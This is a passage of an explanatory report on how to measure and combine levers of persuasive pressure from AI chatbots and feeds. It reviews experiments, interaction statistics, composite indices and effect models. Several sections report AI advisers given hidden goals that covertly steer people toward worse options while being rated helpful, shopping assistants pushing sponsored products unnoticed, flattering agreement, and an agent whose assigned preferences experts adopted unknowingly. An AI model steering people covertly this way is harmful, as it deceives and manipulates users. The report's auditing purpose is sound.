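People in the study could also sign a petition, seek professional advice, or give up some of a cash bonus to donate to a cause, back an investment or try a food supplement. None of the six comparisons of these actions between the two chatbots showed a detectable difference. In the policy experiments, 14.7% of people donated after talking to the version with cues and 14.6% after talking to the version without them.

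The health results look like better evidence for the power of cues, since the instruction raised the share who changed sides by 14 points, but part of that gain may have come from making the chatbot livelier rather than more manipulative. People found the goal-only health chatbot dull and rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the version with cues and more than 4 for either version in the policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety rules on health made its replies repetitive. They did not count cues in the health conversations, so their data can't separate the effect of the cues from the effect of a livelier chatbot.

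### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also examined whether people changed their beliefs or behavior more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in both. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. A single count of all eight cues would therefore combine cues that have opposite associations with change.

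These are correlations, and the causation may run in either direction. A frightening reply may put people off, but a chatbot may also use fear when it is already failing to persuade. The researchers did not randomly assign individual cues or adjust for running many tests at once, which makes chance findings more likely. They also revised these results after finding a data-filtering error. The correlations are a good reason not to treat all cues alike, but they are too weak to set a weight for each one.

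A count reported as 30.3% is less exact than it looks. A language model did the counting, and its labels matched those of experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. When experts labeled a small sample of hard cases, they agreed with ordinary human labelers no more often than chance, and their agreement with the language model was only a little better. People can read the same reply as an appeal to fear or as a fair warning, but the count has to treat it as one or the other.

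The count also depends on whether the users are real or simulated. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the chatbot used cues in 64.5% of its replies with the instruction and 22.3% with only the goal, more than twice the rates with real people. Companies often test chatbots on simulated users because it is quick and harms nobody. Such tests may be useful for comparing two models, but their raw rates could greatly overstate how often real users see these cues.

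The same count also doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were less likely to become firmer in their beliefs but more likely to commit money.

### Steering without pushy features

A system can also steer people while remaining polite, helpful and even truthful. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 233 people, who asked an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of established influence tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026)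 describes the experiment.

The hidden objective shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. The tactics did not reliably increase the shift. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier report of the research, found that the adviser given tactics used charm more than guilt trips. Between 76% and 87% of people called the steering advisers helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have exposed them. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile. Some people suspected, without prompting, that the adviser had an ulterior motive.

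In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI shopping assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. With sponsored placement in the search engine, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when the assistant promoted the sponsored books. Most participants did not notice any steering. An auditor can count the sponsored links on a search page, but a paid recommendation in a conversation looks much like an unpaid one.

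An AI can shift opinions without addressing an argument to anyone, through suggested phrases of a few words that contain almost nothing for a rhetoric scorer to score. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on *Science Advances* research in which people wrote with a tool that suggested their next words. The suggestions leaned toward one side of an issue such as the death penalty, and the writers' opinions moved the same way. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the experiments involved more than 2,500 people, who were unaware of the influence. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

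Agreeing with people can also influence them. A study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that when users asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than people did, and that such replies changed what users were inclined to do. DarkBench counts flattering agreement, but none of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers it, so the same chatbot could do badly on the first audit and well on the second.

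Not every pleasant conversation with an AI persuades people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. The participants knew whom they were talking to, and the money would have been their own. An AI did increase real donations in the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues described earlier, so the difference may be whether the AI argues for one side.

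### Experts and a coin flip

The clearest case of influence that a feature count would miss comes from an experiment in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, a paper the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory program.

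The task required four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure a farm's success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent had instructions to make an honest case, leave the data alone and give way if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. The participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

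Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favored the other one. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking people how much an AI has influenced them therefore can't replace measuring its influence.

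The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. A coin flip also decided whether the agent favored expanding or ending the program, and this preference moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. But the agent may have had most of its influence earlier. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

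Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. This is the gap between two opposite pushes, so it needs converting before it can go into an estimate of pressure. If people would have split evenly with a neutral agent, one push moved them by about 36 points. The even split is an assumption, because the experiment had no neutral agent.

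An agent can influence people this way without a dark pattern or a manipulative cue. This agent gave reasons for a defensible option, which counts as rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, and following its advice was not a mistake. An audit of its language might find nothing wrong. The researchers detected the influence only by giving the same agent opposite preferences and comparing what people chose. An auditor with access to a system's instructions could run the same test, and 50 participants are enough to detect an effect this large.

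## Do the levers add up, multiply or cancel out?

The coin-flip experiment measured the combined influence of everything the agent did. Most persuasion experiments instead vary one lever and hold the others constant. To combine their results, we need to know whether the levers change each other's effects. For example, an expert source might make a personalized message more convincing, or it might make the personalization unnecessary.

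An interaction is the amount by which two levers together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a confident tone alone adds 2 points of persuasion and an expert source alone adds 3. If a message with both adds 5 points, there is no interaction. If it adds 7, the levers reinforce each other and the interaction is +2. If it adds only 3, the levers overlap and the interaction is −2, because the tone adds nothing to the effect of the expert source. If it adds nothing, the levers cancel each other out and the interaction is −5.

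The answer can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Imagine that 10% of people sign a petition after a plain message, 20% after a message with either lever and 40% after a message with both. Each lever alone adds 10 percentage points, but together they add 30 instead of the expected 20, so they seem to reinforce each other. Measured as a ratio, each lever doubles the number of signatures and the two together quadruple it, as expected if their effects multiply. An auditor who reports an interaction therefore has to say which scale they used.

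### Why researchers know so few interactions

Testing two levers for an interaction takes four groups, which get neither lever, only the first, only the second, or both. Researchers call this a factorial experiment. Each additional lever doubles the number of groups, so three levers need 8 and five need 32. An experiment with 32 groups could estimate the five levers' own effects and 26 interactions, ten of them between pairs. The added groups would not require more participants to measure each lever's average effect, because half of all participants would still receive any given lever.

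Estimating an interaction takes far more people than estimating the effect of one lever, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people take part and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. Comparing the half who received a lever with the half who did not gives an estimate with a standard error, or typical chance error, of 2σ/√N. An interaction is estimated from four averages, each based on a quarter of the people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the lever's own effect, its ratio to the standard error is only a quarter as large. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the experiment needs 4² = 16 times as many people to estimate the interaction with the same ratio.

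On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, for instance, researchers would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a lever that adds 2 points. To detect an interaction of 1 point, they would need about 78,400, slightly more than took part in the levers study's three experiments combined.

The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. In Gelman's example, a treatment moves one group by 15 points and another by 25, so the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. If the effects were 10 and 30, detecting the interaction would require only 4 times as many people as detecting the main effect, and if they were 0 and 40, it would require no more. Small experiments can detect an interaction when one lever practically switches another on or off, but they will usually miss subtler ones. Data Colada, a blog about research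 methods, gives a similar calculation for a factor that weakens an effect by 70%. If the original two-group study had 100 people, the four-group study needs 800.

Underpowered studies also exaggerate the interactions they find. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does get a statistically significant result, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size. Data Colada points out that researchers sometimes claim an interaction without testing for one, because a lever had a significant effect in one group but not in another. The two effects could be nearly identical, such as 2.1 and 1.9 points, with only one reaching significance.

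### Combinations in conversations with AI

The levers study included a four-group test, but it combined two ways of training a model to persuade rather than two of the five levers. One was fine-tuning, which meant training an existing model further on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The other was a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 other conversations to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with neither method, each method alone, and both together.

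The reward model added 2.32 points of persuasion. Fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be chance (p = 0.230). If the two effects simply added up, chance would produce an apparent interaction at least as large as the one observed in about 56% of such experiments (p = 0.558). A rough calculation from these figures suggests the trial could rule out an interaction much larger than 1 point, but not one of half a point. Because fine-tuning had so little effect, the reward model also had little to reinforce.

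The "mega" prompt, which offered the model several strategies at once, produced a smaller gain than the information prompt alone, so the effects did not add up here either. This was not a factorial test, because the model chose which strategies to use. But a conversation has limited room, so a model that tells a story has less room for evidence.

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues combined two of the five levers, tone and personalization. An assistant with both a warm tone and open references to people's backgrounds lost less than an assistant with either feature alone. If the separate losses had added up, it would have lost about 14 points. Perhaps a remark about someone's hobbies seems less odd from a friendly speaker. The size of this interaction is very uncertain because each group had only about 100 people.

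### Combined nudges

Field trials of nudges measure behavior rather than opinions, and some are much larger. Metcalfe's *Do nudges crowd each other out?* describes an experiment with 42,100 households in Southern California in the summer of 2014. Some households received a report on their overall electricity use, some a report on their use at times of peak demand, and some both. On three days of peak demand, the general report cut electricity use by 2.1% and the peak report by 3.8%. Together they cut it by 6.8%, slightly more than the 5.9% sum of their separate effects. Metcalfe describes the nudges as additive.

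Fang, Goette and colleagues (2023), in *Complementarities in behavioral interventions*, found two nudges that reinforced each other. They fitted smart meters in the showers of 351 students in Bonn and Cologne for three months. A display showing some students their water use as they showered saved about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy per shower. Emailed reports on the energy and carbon dioxide involved had no detectable effect on their own. Students who got both saved 0.23 kilowatt-hours more per shower than those who got only the display, a benefit that testing the reports alone would have missed.

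Fang and colleagues explain this with a model in which the effects of obstacles to a decision multiply. Suppose a student notices half of the water they use and knows about half of the harm it does. Only a quarter of the harm then affects their decision. Removing either obstacle raises that share by a quarter, to a half. Removing both raises it by three quarters, to the whole, which is more than the two separate gains combined. Nudges that remove the same obstacle don't have this advantage. The two electricity reports were very similar, which may be why their effects came close to adding up.

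The chances of receiving a message and of accepting it can multiply in the same way. If 20% of users notice a notification and 10% of those accept its message, 2% of users change their minds. Doubling either share raises the result to 4%, and doubling both raises it to 8%, not the 6% predicted by adding the two gains. A lever that gets a message noticed may therefore multiply the effect of one that makes it convincing, provided the extra people who notice it are as easy to persuade as the others. This reasoning doesn't apply to two levers that both affect acceptance.

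Other experiments have found little interaction. In *Can nudging only get you so far?*, Howley and Ocean (2022) tested two social-approval nudges on 1,800 farmers and found limited crowding out, where one nudge weakens another. In an online shopping experiment with 1,096 people, Schallner and Laumer found that an eco-rating label and an option to sort products by sustainability did not reinforce each other. Berney, Bezençon and Holzer combined default options, extra steps and information about other donors in an experiment with 794 people. Combinations tended to increase donations, but an increase alone doesn't show whether the effects added up or partly overlapped.

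In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, Manhardt and Duane (2026) reported a smaller experiment in which nudges worked against each other. They asked people to open up to ten boxes one at a time and accept the one with the most money, without being able to go back. Eight groups covered every combination, including none, of three nudges: a counter showing how many boxes they had opened, information about other players, and a highlighted option. People who saw only the counter accepted $192.21 on average, the most of any group, while those who saw the counter and the information about other players accepted $181.83, the least.

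But only 181 people took part, or about 23 per group. The estimated interaction was a loss of $8.63, with a standard error of $4.59, so the data fit both a loss of nearly $18 and no loss at all. A second measure of the outcome gave a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is worth testing in a larger sample, as Manhardt and Duane recommend, but it is too uncertain to justify subtracting anything from an estimate of total pressure.

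Another problem with combining cues is that each added cue makes the message longer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) solved this by giving every product description three slots, one each for social proof, authority and scarcity. Each slot held either the cue or a neutral sentence, so all eight versions had three sentences. The test detected no interaction between the cues, but it covered only six pairs of products and could have missed a moderate interaction. The shoppers were AI models rather than people, though the method would work equally well with human readers.

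Together, these experiments make it reasonable to start by assuming that the effects of levers that work in similar ways add up. They don't justify treating the interaction as exactly zero, especially when one lever might remove an obstacle that blocks another.

### Health messages on Weibo

Real messages often combine far more features than a factorial experiment can easily handle. In *Multi-element Persuasion in Social Media Health Communication*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in 1.8 million posts by 487 verified health accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo. A language model labeled each post's source, appeals, framing and evidence. The researchers then examined which additions to a basic type of message were associated with more likes, comments and shares.

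Posts with two to four added elements generally did better than simpler ones, and the gains flattened beyond four. Some combinations did worse than their parts might suggest. Among posts built around a story, for example, those with expert evidence got a weaker response. The most-followed accounts succeeded with simpler messages, averaging 1.67 added elements in their successful combinations, compared with 2.03 for the least-followed accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a prominent source depends less on the message, which would mean that authority and content overlap.

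These results are correlational. The researchers did not assign messages to accounts, and a famous doctor's followers may like a short joke because they already like the doctor. The difference is only about a third of an element. Follower counts mix authority with reach, and likes and shares don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The pattern suggests an interaction worth testing, but we can't use it to estimate the interaction's size.

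### Slowing the AI down

Researchers can also learn what makes a system persuasive by removing a feature, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did in their comparison of AI and human persuaders. The AI had already outperformed 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could check what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still outperformed the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

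The researchers then restricted some of the AI's conversations to human speed and length. Normally it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words. The restricted version took about 92 seconds to reply and wrote about 55 words, much like the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The restricted AI, like the coached debaters, still moved people by nearly 10 points compared with a non-political conversation, so it kept roughly 70% of its usual effect. The other 30% depended on writing a lot, quickly. Both versions of the AI held conversations of about the same number of turns, so the faster version's larger effect was not just a result of keeping people talking.

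Much of the lost persuasive force seems to have come from the AI giving less information. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On 0-to-100 scales, people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. People also found the restricted AI more humanlike, but this did not make up for the lost information.

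But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the figures on coaching imply that the debaters made fewer than 5, yet the two were equally persuasive. Either the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or the slow, short replies made the AI less persuasive in some way besides reducing its number of claims. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

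Removing a lever shows how much persuasive effect a message would lose without it, which can differ from what the lever adds alone. In the earlier example, tone alone added 2 points, authority alone added 3 and both together added 7. Removing tone from the full message would reduce the effect by 4 points, and removing authority would reduce it by 5. These losses add up to 9 points, more than the whole message achieved. A removal test is useful to a regulator deciding whether to restrict a lever, but it gives that lever's share of the total only if the levers don't interact.

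### Does authority matter more when people think less?

The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicts an interaction between levers in which authority matters more when people do less "elaboration", or thinking about the arguments. People who are able and motivated to think take the "central route" and judge a message by its reasons. Others take the "peripheral route" and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

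Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recorded report that argued for a compulsory exam before graduation. The researchers told half of them that the exam might start the following year, and the other half that it might start in ten years, too late to affect them. They attributed the report either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Half the students heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones.

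As predicted, the expert source made a significant difference only when the exam was ten years away, and argument quality mattered more when the exam was close. But with about 18 students in each of the eight groups, the interaction between involvement and expertise only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.92, p < 0.05). The experiment also showed that authority is hard to separate from content. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised students' ratings of the source's qualifications by 2.7 points, while the expert label raised them by only 1.1.

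Chaiken (1980) similarly found that people with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. People with more at stake leaned slightly the other way. Petty and colleagues objected to using the number of arguments in such a test, because listeners can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them.

The same objection applies to a chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation. People may weigh the claims as arguments, or they may take the amount of evidence as a sign of authority and assume that the case must be strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list both possibilities and say that their data can't distinguish between them. If the second is right, the model predicts that the claims would persuade inattentive people most.

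A later meta-analysis narrowed the prediction considerably. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 data sets from studies that measured people's attitudes at least twice after a message. Credibility mattered more to people with less ability or motivation to think, but only if they had no existing opinion and could not form one from the message itself. Even then, the effect of credibility faded rapidly. An expert's name may therefore add more pressure to an advertisement for an unfamiliar product than to an argument about abortion, on which most people already have opinions.

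This result also links authority to frequency. Kumkale and colleagues counted repetition among the things that help people think about a message, because a second hearing gives them another chance to consider its content. For a new subject, authority may therefore matter more in a single exposure than in a long campaign.

Experiments with AI advice support part of the model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who enjoyed thinking hard were better at resisting an assistant's wrong arguments. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not help people resist, although those with more expertise answered more questions correctly. These findings fit the idea that effort helps people recognize bad arguments, but they do not show whether a more authoritative assistant would have been more persuasive to participants who enjoyed thinking less.

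*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested whether personalization affected novice and experienced investors differently. People with less investment experience felt more influenced by the AI's advice and tended to move further toward it. But neither personalizing the AI's style nor using details of the person's situation had a reliably different effect on the two groups. Some people can therefore be easier to persuade overall without being more sensitive to a particular lever.

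### Why reach is different

Reach is the number of people who receive a message, not a property of the message itself. If a leaflet's new readers respond like the existing ones, doubling its reach doubles the total change and leaves the average change per reader the same. Reach therefore multiplies the combined effect of the other levers, even if those levers only add together. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, exposure varies far more across online content than persuasiveness per exposure does, so reach can matter more than wording in mass persuasion.

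Reach can still change the effect on each person when people talk to each other. The Facebook voting message, for example, spread through close friends. Someone may hear a widely shared claim again from a colleague, which raises its frequency, or take its popularity as a sign that it is true. Conversation can also weaken a message if one reader spots a flaw and tells the others. A growing campaign may also have to move from people who are easy to persuade to those who are not.

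An experiment that randomly assigns individuals can't measure these changes, because the message has the same reach for all its participants. Researchers would have to randomize whole towns or schools. They could send a message to a tenth of the residents in some towns and nine-tenths in others, then compare recipients in the two groups of towns. To find out whether reach changes the effect of tone or authority, they would also have to vary that feature of the message between towns. The effective sample size would then depend largely on the number of towns, and detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect could take 16 times as many towns as detecting the main effect.

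## How can the levers be combined into one estimate?

Reach multiplies the effect of the other levers, so a formula that adds it to them can rank two systems in the wrong order. The two main ways to get a single figure are a composite index, which scores each lever separately and then combines the scores, and an effect model, which multiplies the number of people reached by the average effect on them. An auditor can calculate an index from a description of a system, but an effect model also requires evidence of how people respond to the system.

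### A loud system and a gentle one

Two hypothetical systems promote the same policy. System A is a chatbot that uses an urgent tone and claims expertise. It has one conversation with each of 10,000 people, which raises the share who support the policy by 8 percentage points. System B is a news feed with 50 million users. It mixes in mildly favorable stories, which reach 60% of users and raise support among them by 0.05 percentage points.

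An effect model gives the expected number of changed minds, meaning the people a system wins over minus any it puts off:

- System A: 10,000 × 0.08 = 800
- System B: 50,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.0005 = 15,000

For a composite index, suppose that an auditor scores each lever from 1 to 10 and tries three ways of combining the scores.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 9 | 1 |
| Authority | 8 | 3 |
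| Personalization | 2 | 3 |
| Frequency | 1 | 4 |
| Reach | 1 | 9 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| **Geometric mean** | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| **Highest score** | 9 | 9 |

The arithmetic mean of the five scores ranks A higher, and taking the highest score produces a tie. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the scores, ranks B higher, but it doesn't show that B changes almost 19 times as many minds.

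B reaches 3,000 times as many people as A, but A's effect on each person is 160 times as large, so B changes 18.75 times as many minds (3,000 / 160). The index loses this difference because the scoring compresses the 3,000-fold gap in reach into 8 points, the same as the gap in tone. The mean then adds the scores, so A's high scores for tone and authority offset its tiny audience.

Real content also varies widely in audience size. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, a researcher on the levers study, high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than other content. An index that gives every lever the same ten-point range hides that difference.

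An index that adds scores can still rank the two systems correctly if the scores are the logarithms of the audience and the effect per person, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But an auditor who knows the effect well enough to take its logarithm can multiply it by the audience directly and get a number of people rather than a point score.

### Scales and weights

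An auditor without data on effects may still want an index. The usual guide to building one is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It was written for people who compare countries, but much of its advice also applies to systems that persuade.

The first step is to put unlike quantities, such as millions of viewers and urgent phrases per page, on a common scale. Ranking the systems is the simplest method, but it discards the distances between them. B would rank above A on reach whether its audience was twice as large or 3,000 times as large. Standardization subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which preserves relative distances but lets extreme values dominate. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, and places the rest proportionally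 between them.

Suppose a third system reaches 3 million people, while A reaches 10,000 and B reaches 30 million. Min-max scaling gives the third system a reach score of 0.10, or 0.71 if the auditor takes logarithms first. Without logarithms, adding a fourth system that reaches 3 billion people would lower B's score from 1 to 0.01, although B had not changed.

The next step is to choose weights, which the OECD handbook describes as "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Equal weights are a judgment too, and they can turn out unequal by accident. If an index contains 15 features of a message's language and one measure of reach, all weighted equally, reach counts for only about 6% of the total. Overlapping measures cause a similar problem. A banner that reads "order in the next ten minutes" might raise both a score for urgent tone and a score for manipulative cues, so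 the index would count it twice.

Some indices take their weights from experts, who each divide 100 points among the components. The handbook recommends this for no more than 10 or 12 components, because experts find it hard to weight a longer list consistently. It also warns that experts may give more points to problems they think politicians have neglected than to those that contribute most to the total.

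The weights in an average determine how much a change in one component offsets a change in another. With equal weights, a one-point fall in tone cancels a one-point rise in reach. If each of the 8 points between A and B on the reach scale multiplies audience size by the same factor, that factor is about 2.7. A company could then nearly triple its audience, soften its tone by one point and keep the same score, which few auditors would accept if asked directly.

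The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. The handbook applies five weighting methods to the same data on technological achievement in 23 countries. Norway comes 5th with one method and 16th with another.

### Compensation

An index allows compensation if a high score on one lever can offset a low score on another. The handbook gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, though their living conditions would be very different. The geometric mean penalizes the uneven country, giving it 2.14 and the other 6. It also rewards the uneven country more for improving a weak score. Raising one of its scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point rise increases the other country's by only 4%.

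That advice works only if high scores are good. In an index of pressure, high scores are the concern, and the geometric mean, supposedly the stricter method, makes an extreme score on one lever harder to see. A system that scores 10 on one lever and 1 on the other four has an arithmetic mean of 2.8 but a geometric mean of only 1.6.

The geometric mean also encourages the wrong changes. System A could reduce its mean from 2.7 to 2.4 by cutting its personalization score from 2 to 1, but it would have to cut its tone score from 9 to 4.5 to get the same reduction. A company that wanted a better score would therefore cut personalization, which it barely used, and leave the urgent tone alone.

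Another difficulty is that a single score of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. This is right for reach, since a message that nobody receives exerts no pressure. But a broadcast with no personalization can still persuade people across a country, and the geometric mean would wrongly put its pressure at zero.

Using the highest lever score as the total prevents low scores on the other levers from offsetting an extreme one. But a system that scores 9 on every lever then gets the same total as a system that scores 9 on one and 1 on the rest. The highest score is therefore better for flagging an extreme lever than for measuring total pressure.

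Adding scores also assumes that the levers don't interact, which the experiments on combined levers only partly support. The handbook's example of this assumption failing comes from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together do more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

### Testing whether an index is stable

The handbook recommends recalculating an index with different components, scales, weights and ways of combining them, and then reporting how much the results change. A ranks above B when each of the five levers counts for 20% of the total, but raising the weight of reach to only 22% and reducing the other four equally puts B ahead.

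An auditor can also draw the weights at random many times and count how often each system ranks higher. If each weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before rescaling, A ranks higher in about 55% of draws. That is close to even, so an honest auditor would report that the index can't separate the two systems.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. If A scored 10 on tone, authority and personalization, it would outrank B under many more sets of weights, but B would still change more minds. According to the handbook, these tests cannot replace a sound theory of how the components fit together. It also recommends comparing an index with something measurable that it ought to predict. For pressure, that means checking whether messages with higher scores change more minds in experiments. Existing scores for persuasive language have predicted this poorly.

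A simple count of checkable claims has done better. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the average number of these claims per conversation, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect among 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders. An auditor might use this count to estimate how persuasive a political chatbot is, then multiply by its reach. But the 89% applies to group averages, so it doesn't show that the count can predict one person's response. The figure also comes from debates about policy, and the same researchers note earlier evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

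### The effect model in detail

Because later exposures usually add less, the full effect model uses a separate estimate for each number of exposures:

T = Σ N(f) × E(f)

where N(f) is the number of people with exactly f exposures, E(f) is the average effect of f exposures compared with none, and Σ means adding up the results for every value of f. If System B's 30 million people fall into three groups, the calculation might look like this:

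| Exposures per person | People | Effect (percentage points) | Expected changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 0.02 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 8 million | 0.08 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 2 million | 0.23 | 4,600 |
| **All** | 30 million | 0.05 on average | 15,000 |

These people have 100 million exposures between them. Multiplying the number of exposures by the effect of a first exposure would give 20,000 changes of mind, a third too many. Multiplying the number of people by the same effect would give 6,000, far too few. The heaviest users make up 7% of the audience but account for 31% of the changes. If the exposures were months apart, the auditor would also need the carry-over formula to allow for fading.

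The formula has no separate terms for tone, authority and personalization because E(f) already includes their effects. Ideally, E(f) comes from an experiment that tests the whole message, so it also includes any interactions between the levers. An auditor who added up separate estimates for each lever would have to assume that the levers don't interact.

B's lead over A survives large changes in the assumptions, though not every combination of them.

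| Assumption | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 800 | 15,000 |
| B reaches 5% of its users instead of 60% | 800 | 1,250 |
| B's effect is a tenth as large | 800 | 1,500 |
| B has both the smaller reach and the smaller effect | 800 | 125 |
| A persuades everyone it talks to | 10,000 | 15,000 |

As the last row shows, a test of persuasiveness alone cannot settle the comparison, because even a perfect persuader can't change the minds of more people than it reaches.

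Still, B's total depends on an effect that would be extremely hard to measure. If about half of people support the policy, an experiment needs roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting A's effect of 8 points, and about 16 million in each group to have the same chance of detecting B's effect of 0.05 points. A smaller experiment that measured B's effect to within 1 point either way would be consistent with anything from a net loss of 285,000 supporters to a net gain of 315,000. In practice, only the company that runs the feed could do the larger experiment. Everyone else would have to extrapolate from studies of stronger messages, and any error in the estimated effect would be multiplied by 30 million people.

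### Counting reach once

An effect model should multiply each effect by the number of people it applies to. B's effect of 0.05 points applies to the 60% of users who saw the stories. The intent-to-treat effect, averaged over all users, would be 0.03 points, because 40% saw none of them. The auditor can multiply 0.05 points by the 30 million people who saw the stories, or 0.03 points by all 50 million users, and get 15,000 either way.

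Multiplying the intent-to-treat effect of 0.03 points by the 30 million people reached gives 9,000, which is 40% too low because the calculation adjusts for the unreached users twice. This error is easy to make because published studies often report only the intent-to-treat effect, and a platform may report only the number of people reached. The intent-to-treat effect also transfers to a new population only if the message reaches about the same share of people as in the experiment.

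The calculation also has to use the same outcome throughout. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how much AI conversations increased support for a petition with how much they increased signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the two effects were uncorrelated. A system's total for opinions therefore can't be used as its total for actions, even with a conversion factor.

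Finally, the formula compares exposure with no exposure, but people who stop using one source of persuasion often turn to another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the net impact on society depends on what AI persuasion displaces. If A's conversations replaced television advertisements that would have persuaded 500 of the same people, A's total would still be 800, but only 300 more people would support the policy than if A had never existed. The total therefore measures A's persuasive pressure but overstates how much would change if a regulator removed A.

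### The persuasion rate

Economists often summarize a message's effect with the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who receive the message and were not already going to act as it urges. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of voters, shoppers and donors. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who adopt the behavior.
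- eT and eC are the shares of those groups who receive the message.
- y0 is the share who would adopt the behavior if there were no message. Researchers who can't observe it use yC instead.

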